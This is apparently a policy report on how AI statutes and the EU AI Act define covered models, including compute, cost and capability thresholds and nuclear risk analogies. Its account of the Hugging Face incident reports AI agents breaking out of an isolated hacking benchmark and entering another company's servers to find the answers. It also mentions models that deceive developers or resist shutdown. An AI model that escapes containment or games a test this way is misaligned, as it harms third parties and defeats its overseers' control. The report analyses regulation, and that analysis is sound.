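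A spending test used alone would catch this laboratory. But spending is hard to measure consistently, because the total depends on whether salaries, failed experiments and chips bought for later use count as AI development. A company that owns its data centres will also report different costs from one that rents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) avoids this last problem by pricing a system's computing power at the U.S. market rate for cloud computing, whatever the developer paid. It also adds together the revenue of a company and its affiliates (companies under common control), so a developer could not escape coverage by moving a model into a subsidiary.

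California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have put duties on operators of large computing clusters and on auditors, as well as on developers. CSIS found that later state laws are narrower and mostly apply only to developers.

### Tests for the model

Most of these laws classify a model by its training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The American threshold of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's 2023 order, which CSIS says is still the reference point for most state bills. The EU uses a threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest duties.

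The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would know that the model was above the European threshold and below the American one months before learning what it could do.

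But compute is only a proxy for ability. Newsom warned in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those SB 1047 covered. Legislators have tried to address this problem with cost tests that cover cheaper models. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if the computing used to train them cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the clause was prompted by the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million. New York later dropped the clause, and CSIS points out that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that a distillation rule would not cover.

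Michigan's H.B. 4668 would apply to a developer that spends over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on all its models within twelve months. The second figure includes spending on the experiments that lead up to a cheap final training run. Counting that spending is probably better than naming a technique in the law, though a company that starts from someone else's published model might never spend $100 million.

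An official with the power to designate models can bring a small one under the law directly. The European Commission has this power, and the NSA director has a version of it under Executive Order 14409. California considered a weaker provision for SB 53, under which the attorney general would have reported to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but covering them would have required a new statute. The legislature dropped that provision. Designation leaves developers uncertain, since no company can work out in advance what an official will decide.

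| Test | Example | Can a developer predict the result before training? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU; 10²⁶ in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act | Yes, approximately | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Cost of computing | $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act | Roughly, but the result moves with cloud prices | Cheap models |
| Revenue | $500 million for "large" developers in California and New York | Yes, from the accounts | Rich companies with no sales |
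| Development spending | $1 billion over three years in the FRONTIER Act, alongside a revenue test | Yes, if the accounting rules are clear | Companies that build on others' models |
| Designation | European Commission; NSA director | No | Models that officials have not examined |

Outsiders cannot easily check a compute figure. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The top group contains no model from Anthropic or Google, more likely because they have not disclosed their compute than because their training runs were small. A regulator without inspection powers would therefore have to rely on developers to report whether their models exceed a compute threshold.

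### The EU AI Act's regime for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines a compute threshold with designation and has a regulator to enforce both. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to CSIS, these duties start at 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

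A model belongs to this upper class if it has "high impact capabilities". The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission then does not have to prove anything about the model's abilities, and the provider must prove that the model lacks high impact capabilities.

Article 52, as adopted in 2024, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. It can be hard to say when a developer knows this, because plans change during a long training run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed requiring notification when a developer commits the resources for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. They also saw a need to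 clarify how certain the developer must be. Under their proposal, the regulator would learn of a model before it existed, giving both sides time to prepare.

The provider may then contest the presumption. The Commission's guidelines require it to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). On that wording, a provider could not remove a highly capable model from the upper class by pointing to strong safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably belong to the same class despite their different safeguards.

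The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria are in an annex to the Act and include the number of parameters and the number of users. A developer can therefore read the criteria in advance, but it cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate its model, as it could calculate whether the model exceeds the compute threshold.

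Companies that modify someone else's model may become providers themselves. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, reports that the guidelines presume this has happened with a systemic-risk model when the modification uses more than a third of the threshold compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, assumed in 2025 that no existing modification was that large. The rule does not cover ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own data, or anyone who strips the safeguards from a published model, which may take very little compute.

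The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, the Act does not generally require the Commission's approval before a release. A provider that has met its duties can launch, and the Commission needs a reason to intervene.

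Because the Act imposes duties without requiring approval, a rough compute threshold does less damage. If a harmless model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider must do some testing and paperwork. Under the MONITOR Act's approval rule, the same mistake would keep the model off the market until the regulator acted. A law that requires approval therefore needs a more accurate definition of what it covers, or a quick way for developers to show that it shouldn't cover their model.

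So far, the EU has mostly asked providers for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute. Verification matters because the strictest duties depend on a compute figure that providers calculate themselves.

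### How a compute line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. Researchers disagree about the rate, so we can run the calculation with two assumed values, threefold and sixfold a year, for an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

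| Years later | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The compute needed to train a model with this ability falls below the EU's threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and a little over 15 at the faster one. If Congress passed the July FRONTIER Act in mid-2027, the first outside assessment under it could take about two years. By then a newcomer could match a 2027 model trained at the American threshold with between a ninth and a thirty-sixth of the compute, and have no duties under the bill.

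The European figure dates from 2023. An ability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then would need about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026 at the threefold rate. At the sixfold rate it would need 4.6 × 10²², below the 10²³ at which even the EU's basic duties begin. These figures assume that the gains apply equally to every ability, which is probably untrue. A small model may match an old large one on a coding test and still answer virology questions far less accurately.

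The largest developers use more compute each year, so a fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would cross 10²⁵ FLOP within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies.

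Lawmakers therefore have to choose what a compute threshold is for. If the law is meant to cover the few most capable models of the day, the threshold should rise with the frontier, as France and Germany want. If it is meant to cover models that can help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, the threshold should fall as those abilities take less compute to develop. No single threshold can do both. A compute threshold works best for deciding which models to examine, with some other test for danger.

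Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this by a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without a new legislative process. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April, and the figure was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July.

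A threshold set in dollars also drifts. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the price of computing halved, it would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold would rise without any change in the law. That increase suits a law aimed at frontier models, but it would weaken a law aimed at a fixed danger.

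### Internal use, limited access, public access and published weights

A model deployed only inside the company has no outside users, but it may have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and, through them, the internet. A release law would not apply to internal use unless it expressly included it. The state laws require only that a large developer's safety plan cover decisions about internal use. The SAFE AI Act draft would require government testing before internal deployment.

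A law that defines release as access by "the public" would not cover access for selected users, such as the partners who received Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Extending the definition to every outside user would cover them, but it would also cover the independent testers who examine a model before launch. Under an approval regime, a developer would then need approval before collecting the evidence that its application requires. The statute needs an exception for testers, with conditions on how they secure the model.

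A developer that offers a model to everyone through its own servers can add a filter, ban an account or switch the model off after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A regulator can therefore let some hosted models launch and correct mistakes afterwards, although each interruption in service harms customers.

Publishing a model's weights differs from hosting the model because nobody can recall published weights. An order to the developer would end its own hosting and perhaps take down the original download page, but anyone who had copied the files could still run the model and train away its refusals. Any check on published weights therefore has to come before publication, and an evaluator should assume that the developer's safeguards will not survive. A regulator could reasonably approve a model for hosted access but not for publication. If a law treats "release" as a single act, the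 regulator must either hold hosted models to the stricter standard or allow weights to be published under the looser one.

Revenue tests also work poorly for published weights, because a company that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which arguably excludes free downloads.

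Updates are the hardest kind of release to define, because developers change their products constantly. The June federal draft required a new transparency report for a "substantial modification" and let the Commerce Secretary set criteria for what is substantial. The EU uses training compute as the measure for companies that modify others' models, but compute doesn't capture changes in safeguards. If Anthropic removed the heavier filters from Fable 5, the public would have something close to Mythos 5 without any further training. A better rule would require a new report when a developer retrains the model, weakens a safeguard named in the last report, or gives the model new means to act, such as internet access. Strengthening a filter should require only a notice, because requiring a full report would give developers a reason to delay fixes.

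### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which had reported the intrusion the week before. OpenAI had been running an internal benchmark of hacking ability and had reduced the models' refusals to measure what they could do. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's solutions.

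Two models took part in the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. OpenAI at first called the other a "pre-release model", but a week later explained that it was a research prototype never intended for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the prototype drove most of the activity and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A compute threshold that covered one model would therefore probably have covered the other, though models of comparable scale may not have used similar amounts of compute.

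A law that regulates models before release might cover a "pre-release model" but not a prototype that its developer never plans to release. Which label fits depends on the developer's plans, and those can change. If coverage depends on what a company intends, the company can keep its most capable model outside the law for as long as it calls the model research.

The three main bills would have dealt with the incident differently. The MONITOR Act requires approval for releases, and the prototype was never a candidate for release. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, approval to sell the model would not obviously have governed how OpenAI tested it with weaker safeguards. The SAFE draft comes closer to covering the incident because it requires testing before internal deployment, but the agents were still being evaluated and were not yet doing the company's work. Mandatory testing could even lead to more accidents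 of this kind unless the law also regulates how developers contain the models they test. The July FRONTIER Act is the most likely of the three to cover the break-in, because it requires any developer above 10²⁶ FLOP to report incidents, including loss of control.

State law is weaker on this point. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, before an event counts as a critical safety incident, while the June federal draft did not. The states do, however, count a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. OpenAI might have had to report on that ground, but this would have been arguable.

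The EU definition has a similar gap. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The prototype alone would probably fall outside the Act, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a product, so the Commission could reach the company through its duties for that model.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European small-business association's complaint that Europe's first response to the break-in was "silence". Uuk reports that by November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. A regulator that can question a company about its safety practices in general depends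 less on the status of any one model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Lieu presented it as a remedy for a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", in a post quoted by The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*. The bill's definitions fit the Hugging Face incident poorly, possibly because the published draft is stamped 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI's disclosure.

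The bill covers a company that operates a system that cost over $100 million in computing to develop, offers "such technology" to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means each system separately, a new model is exempt when it launches. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so under that reading the department could not have ordered Anthropic to shut it down before January 2027. If the phrase means all the large systems a company sells, Anthropic and OpenAI are both covered from the start. A court could accept either reading, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle which applies.

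Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude the prototype. The bill's own text, however, makes outside access part of the definition of the company and defines the technology only by computing cost. A company that qualifies through its commercial products might therefore have to keep a shutdown capability for its unreleased systems too. This reading better fits what Lieu said the bill would do, but it is not easy to find in the text.

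The clause on incidents is a more serious obstacle. An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario contains the same exclusion. OpenAI's agents were in the middle of a structured test. The department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's live servers were not one. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment, and that the agents were still trying to solve the test they had been set. OpenAI's argument is closer to the bill's wording.

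Some exclusion is justified because testers deliberately provoke models into concealing things and resisting shutdown, and a developer that had to report every time they succeeded would soon test less. But this reason applies only while the effects stay inside the test. The exclusion could end as soon as a model acts on a computer that the developer neither owns nor has permission to attack. The incident definition would then have covered OpenAI's agents when they entered another company's systems, whichever model they were running on.

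The department could not make this change itself, because the bill gives it no power to update the definition of an incident. The exclusion for testing would stay until Congress changed it. The bill does require the department to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology by rule, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, which would let officials correct the revenue test or bring in unreleased models. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants the bill passed before this Congress ends.

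## What a capability threshold says

A law needs a capability threshold, which states what a covered model must be able to do before a duty or limit begins. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that tests AI models, defines capability thresholds as points at which specific abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". The companies wrote these thresholds for their own use and can revise them at will, but if a statute or rule used the same words, lawyers would have a reason to interpret each one in their own way.

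### The parts of a threshold

OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability is unusually complete. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company's April 2025 policy on dangerous abilities, sets it at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A threshold of this kind has to settle five things:

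- The actor. A model that brings a biology student up to the level of a laboratory technician may add nothing for a government weapons programme, and a model that helps the programme may be useless to the student.
- The task. Creating a known threat is a lower bar than designing a new one, and writing an exploit is a lower bar than completing an attack.
- The amount of help. Words such as "meaningful" or "significant" could refer to a higher chance of success, less time, lower cost or fewer people.
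- The baseline. Help is always help compared with something, such as a search engine, a textbook or last year's models.
- The safeguards. Testers can examine the model with its refusals and filters removed, or the product as customers will receive it.

The last choice, whether to test the model with its safeguards on, determines what the threshold measures. If testers remove the safeguards, the result shows what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets past its filters, and the law needs a separate rule on which safeguards are good enough for release. If testers leave them on, one test covers both the model's capabilities and its safeguards, but a new jailbreak can suddenly put an unchanged model over the threshold. A sample company framework from METR takes the first approach, defining an unacceptable tier of risk as one that would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and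 security measures".

Bills in Congress tend to name a dangerous task without saying what level of capability counts. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would have the NSA review models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A chemistry textbook assists with chemical weapons to some degree, so the effect of such a review depends on how much assistance counts. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework lists hazards for NIST to write standards about, including agents that escape secure testing environments, but MeriTalk's account gives no level for any of them.

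The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists capabilities without saying how strong they must be. The bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without authorisation, and one of the models behind them was already on sale. If the ability to get into secured systems were enough by itself, the bill would ban a product that people use every day. The sponsors probably mean a much stronger capability, and an agency could specify the level by rule.

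### Compute, capability, risk and harm

A compute threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, and a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm, while a harm threshold limits only the size. Drafts often combine them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Those figures determine which companies and models the rules cover, but not which of those models are dangerous.

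Anthropic's draft bill uses a harm threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and near-term, and the harm would exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The June framework also listed automated research as a catastrophic risk, but Baker Botts does not include it among the grounds for blocking a model.

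The July FRONTIER text uses the same two figures. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who used them to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that they come from the definitions in some frontier AI laws. Sharing figures makes laws easier to compare. But the draft sets a threshold only for the size of the harm, not for its probability. Under "foreseeable" and "near-term", an official could block a model over a one-in-ten chance of a $2 billion loss or over a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

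The company policies address much larger disasters than the statutes do. Anthropic's first policy described catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* quotes that passage and criticises it as hard to turn into measurable indicators. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy defines severe harm on the same scale. The statutory figure for damage is at least a hundred times lower. If a law with the lower figures copied a company's threshold, it could allow the release of a model that helps someone kill sixty people, because the company set the threshold to prevent thousands of deaths.

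Cyberattacks can also cause more than a billion dollars in damage without a frontier model. A White House estimate put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets, at about $10 billion. A harm threshold for cyber risk therefore has to account for the model's contribution. The July FRONTIER text does this with the words "materially contribute", which again leaves open how much help counts.

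*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025)* proposes that, as in established industries, a company or regulator first define the level of risk it accepts, then analyse the risks it has identified, and then add measures until the risk is below that level. Capability thresholds would be derived from the risk limit and serve as warning signs. This order is better in principle because it gives a reason for setting a threshold at a particular point. In practice, developers have mostly started with the thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a survey by an industry body, acknowledges that thresholds vary among companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined the thresholds in an earlier version of its policy and had called itself "uncertain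 how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic kept a more specific list of weapons-related capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations.

### Developers' thresholds as draft law

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless done more to draft thresholds than any legislature, and an agency would probably start from their wording. The table gives OpenAI's two cyber levels, as worded in version 2, and Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

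| | Actor | Task | Amount of help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High (cyber)** | Not stated | Complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Automation that removes "existing bottlenecks" to operating at scale | Implied by "existing", with no date |
| **OpenAI, Critical (cyber)** | None needed | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from a high-level goal | The model does the work without human intervention | None |
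| **Anthropic, CB-1** | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Making or obtaining, and using, known weapons with catastrophic potential | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| **Anthropic, CB-2** | Stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with experts | The same with novel weapons, whose damage could far exceed that of COVID-19 | "Significantly help" | Not stated |

Competent readers could disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face reached the Critical level. One could say that OpenAI's agents, whose task was to solve a benchmark, devised and carried out a complete attack from a high-level goal, which is the second way to reach Critical. Another could say that a company that hosts AI models is not a "hardened" target in the way a power grid or a bank is, and that the techniques were not new. OpenAI evidently read its own definition narrowly, because it later called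 a different model its first at Critical, but a regulator could reasonably have read it more broadly.

The word "many," applied to hardened systems, causes a similar problem because examiners might disagree about whether an exploit that works on three operating systems qualifies. "Reasonably hardened," at the High level, is also open to interpretation. A hospital that installs updates on time but has nobody watching its network at night is reasonably hardened for a hospital, though a bank with the same defenses would be considered poorly defended.

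Anthropic's thresholds can lead to a different kind of disagreement. Its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report that accompanied their launch, stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because CB-2 requires significant help to a capable group and also help towards a novel weapon with exceptional consequences. But a government reviewer might look at the same tests, decide that a large boost to an expert team makes a novel weapon likely enough, and conclude that the model had crossed CB-2. More testing of the model might not resolve the disagreement, because it would be about a prediction.

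A company's internal policy can use "significantly" because the people who apply it can ask the people who wrote it what they meant, but a developer facing fines or a ban needs the definition in writing. An agency could provide one by publishing worked examples on each side of the threshold, as tax authorities do. For the Critical level, an example could specify which kinds of defended system count, how many a model must break into, and how much human help it may have.

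### "Has reached" and "cannot be ruled out"

Tests rarely prove that a model has or lacks an ability, so a law must also specify how certain the agency has to be. The threshold could apply when the agency cannot rule the ability out, or only when it concludes that the model has it. OpenAI reached both conclusions about its model GPT-6 Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical cyber level, and it paused any internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began the rollout to a limited set of customers.

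If a statute had imposed duties on any model that "has reached" Critical, those duties would have begun on 1 September, leaving two days for any review before launch. At least 25 days earlier, the developer had taken the possibility seriously enough to change how its staff worked. A developer could also delay the duties by testing slowly or with little effort, since a weak test does not show that a model has reached Critical.

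If the statute had said "cannot be ruled out", the duties would have begun by 7 August. The developer would have had to show that the ability was absent, so weak testing would have counted against the developer. But nobody can completely rule out an ability, so a cautious official could apply the phrase to nearly any new model, and a developer could not know how much evidence of absence was enough.

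Whether a rule restricts a model that "has reached" a capability threshold or one for which the threshold "cannot be ruled out" can change which models are released. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten has the dangerous ability, and that the test catches 80% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If a model tests positive, the probability that it has the ability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. On the balance of probabilities, the agency could not say that the model "has reached" the threshold, so the first wording would let it through. If a model tests negative, the probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or 2.4%. Taken literally, the ability still "cannot be ruled out", so the second wording would restrict the model.

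The two phrases are more useful when they trigger different duties. A real possibility could be enough to require better security, tighter containment and more testing, which take the developer time and money but don't keep a product from customers. Limits on release could require a positive finding. OpenAI's conduct roughly followed this pattern. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. A statute would still have to set the probability at which a possibility counts as real, or let the agency set it.

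Reaching Critical did not keep Astra off the market either. OpenAI made the released version refuse advanced cyber requests and, according to Axios, limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A law banning all models that reached Critical would have banned Astra even though its safeguards might have been good enough. OpenAI has since continued the line. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, lists GPT-6.2 Astra with a date of 17 November.

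### How nuclear regulators put numbers on "adequate protection"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but does not define the phrase. For three decades regulators interpreted it mainly through engineering rules, which specified the accidents a plant must withstand, how many backup systems it needed and how thick its containment had to be. Regulators presumed that a plant that followed the rules was adequately safe, though nobody had specified how safe that was.

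The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the gap hard to defend. In August 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, published a policy statement with two safety goals. Nuclear plants should cause no significant additional risk to individuals' life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways to generate electricity. The Commission also set numerical targets for two kinds of death. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes.

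An American's yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit for prompt deaths was 5 in 10 million. The yearly risk of death from cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the limit for cancer deaths was 2 in a million. No plant operator can observe risks that small, and calculating them requires assumptions about the weather, the local population and how fast people evacuate. The NRC therefore adopted two surrogates, quantities that engineers can calculate from the plant itself. One is core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that badly damage the reactor's fuel. The other is large early release frequency, the expected rate of accidents in which a lot of radioactivity escapes before people nearby can leave. The Commission endorsed the benchmark for core damage in 1990, and a 1998 regulatory guide applied both surrogates to decisions about changes to plants.

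NUREG-1860, a 2007 report by NRC staff, shows how each surrogate connects to its health limit:

| Surrogate | Benchmark per reactor-year | Chance that a nearby resident dies if it happens | Resulting yearly risk | Health limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large early release frequency | 1 in 100,000 | About 3% (prompt death) | 3 in 10 million | 5 in 10 million |
| Core damage frequency | 1 in 10,000 | About 0.4% (fatal cancer) | 4 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |

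An engineer can estimate a plant's core damage frequency from the failures that could lead to it. Suppose a plant loses outside power three times a century, its backup generators all fail in one of every thousand such losses, and operators then fail to restore power in time in three cases out of ten. That sequence contributes 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.3, or about 9 in a million a year, to the core damage frequency. Adding up all the known sequences gives the total. At the benchmark rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one core damage accident a century.

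The NRC uses its safety goals to state how safe is safe enough, but they are not the legal test. It still presumes that compliance with its rules provides adequate protection, and a federal appeals court held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The calculation can also underestimate the risk that one event will disable several safety systems. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami larger than the designers had planned for disabled most of the backup generators together. Multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have produced a far too low estimate of that risk. Even so, the chain lets a reactor designer see why a valve matters under a statute that mentions only public health.

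### What AI lacks for the same chain

The engineer in that example could look up how often generators fail, because operators have run and tested thousands of them for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, and no one has a record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed so far include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths.

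Gray Swan measures how often attempts to get help with chemical weapons get past a model's safeguards. In its November reports, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Unlike the failure rate of a valve, these rates can change quickly because attackers and developers respond to each other. An attacker who fails can change the wording and try again, then publish whatever works, which raises the rate for everyone else. A developer can also lower the rate by fixing the flaw the next day.

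AI also has no accepted link from capability to harm. In simplified form, the extra number of successful attacks a year that a model causes is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *N* is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, *p*₀ is their chance of success without the model and *p*₁ their chance with it. A capability test can at best tell us something about the two probabilities. Suppose the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a thousand people try each year, the model causes 0.9 extra attacks a year. If ten people try, it causes 0.009, or about one a century. A regulator with a limit of one extra attack every hundred years would ban the model in the first case and allow it in the second, on identical test results. The formula even assumes that *N* stays fixed, though easier attacks may tempt more people to try.

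*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, argues that people should examine the actual pathways to disaster and the mathematics behind seemingly precise claims of catastrophic risk. It accepts that AI tools in the wrong hands can do terrible damage. Those who want strict limits should welcome the same scrutiny, because a threshold will be hard to defend in court if the regulator can't say which pathway it blocks. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related complaint that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law depend on evaluation methods, and on metrics for loss of control and self-improvement, that do not yet exist.

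But nuclear regulation also began without the chain. The first large study to calculate the probability of reactor accidents appeared in 1975, long after dozens of plants had been licensed. Until then, regulators relied on engineering judgement and wide safety margins. An AI agency could do the same with capability thresholds if it admitted choosing them by judgement and recorded the pathway to harm it had assumed, so that it could revise the thresholds in light of later evidence. It could not honestly claim to know the level of risk from a model just below the threshold.

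### The marginal-risk argument

The baseline in a threshold can decide a case by itself. When Commerce acted against Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the ability described in the Amazon paper was already available from other models in use and was routine for cyber defenders. The Atlantic Council infers that, on this account, Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do. Its several premises are not equally strong.

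A capability threshold starts from the principle that a regulator should judge a model by how much it adds to the help attackers can get elsewhere. If they can already get the same help from another source, removing the model hurts its legitimate users and protects nobody. The usual reply is that small additions add up. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a tenth over the best model already available. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise that chance to about 2.6 times its original level.

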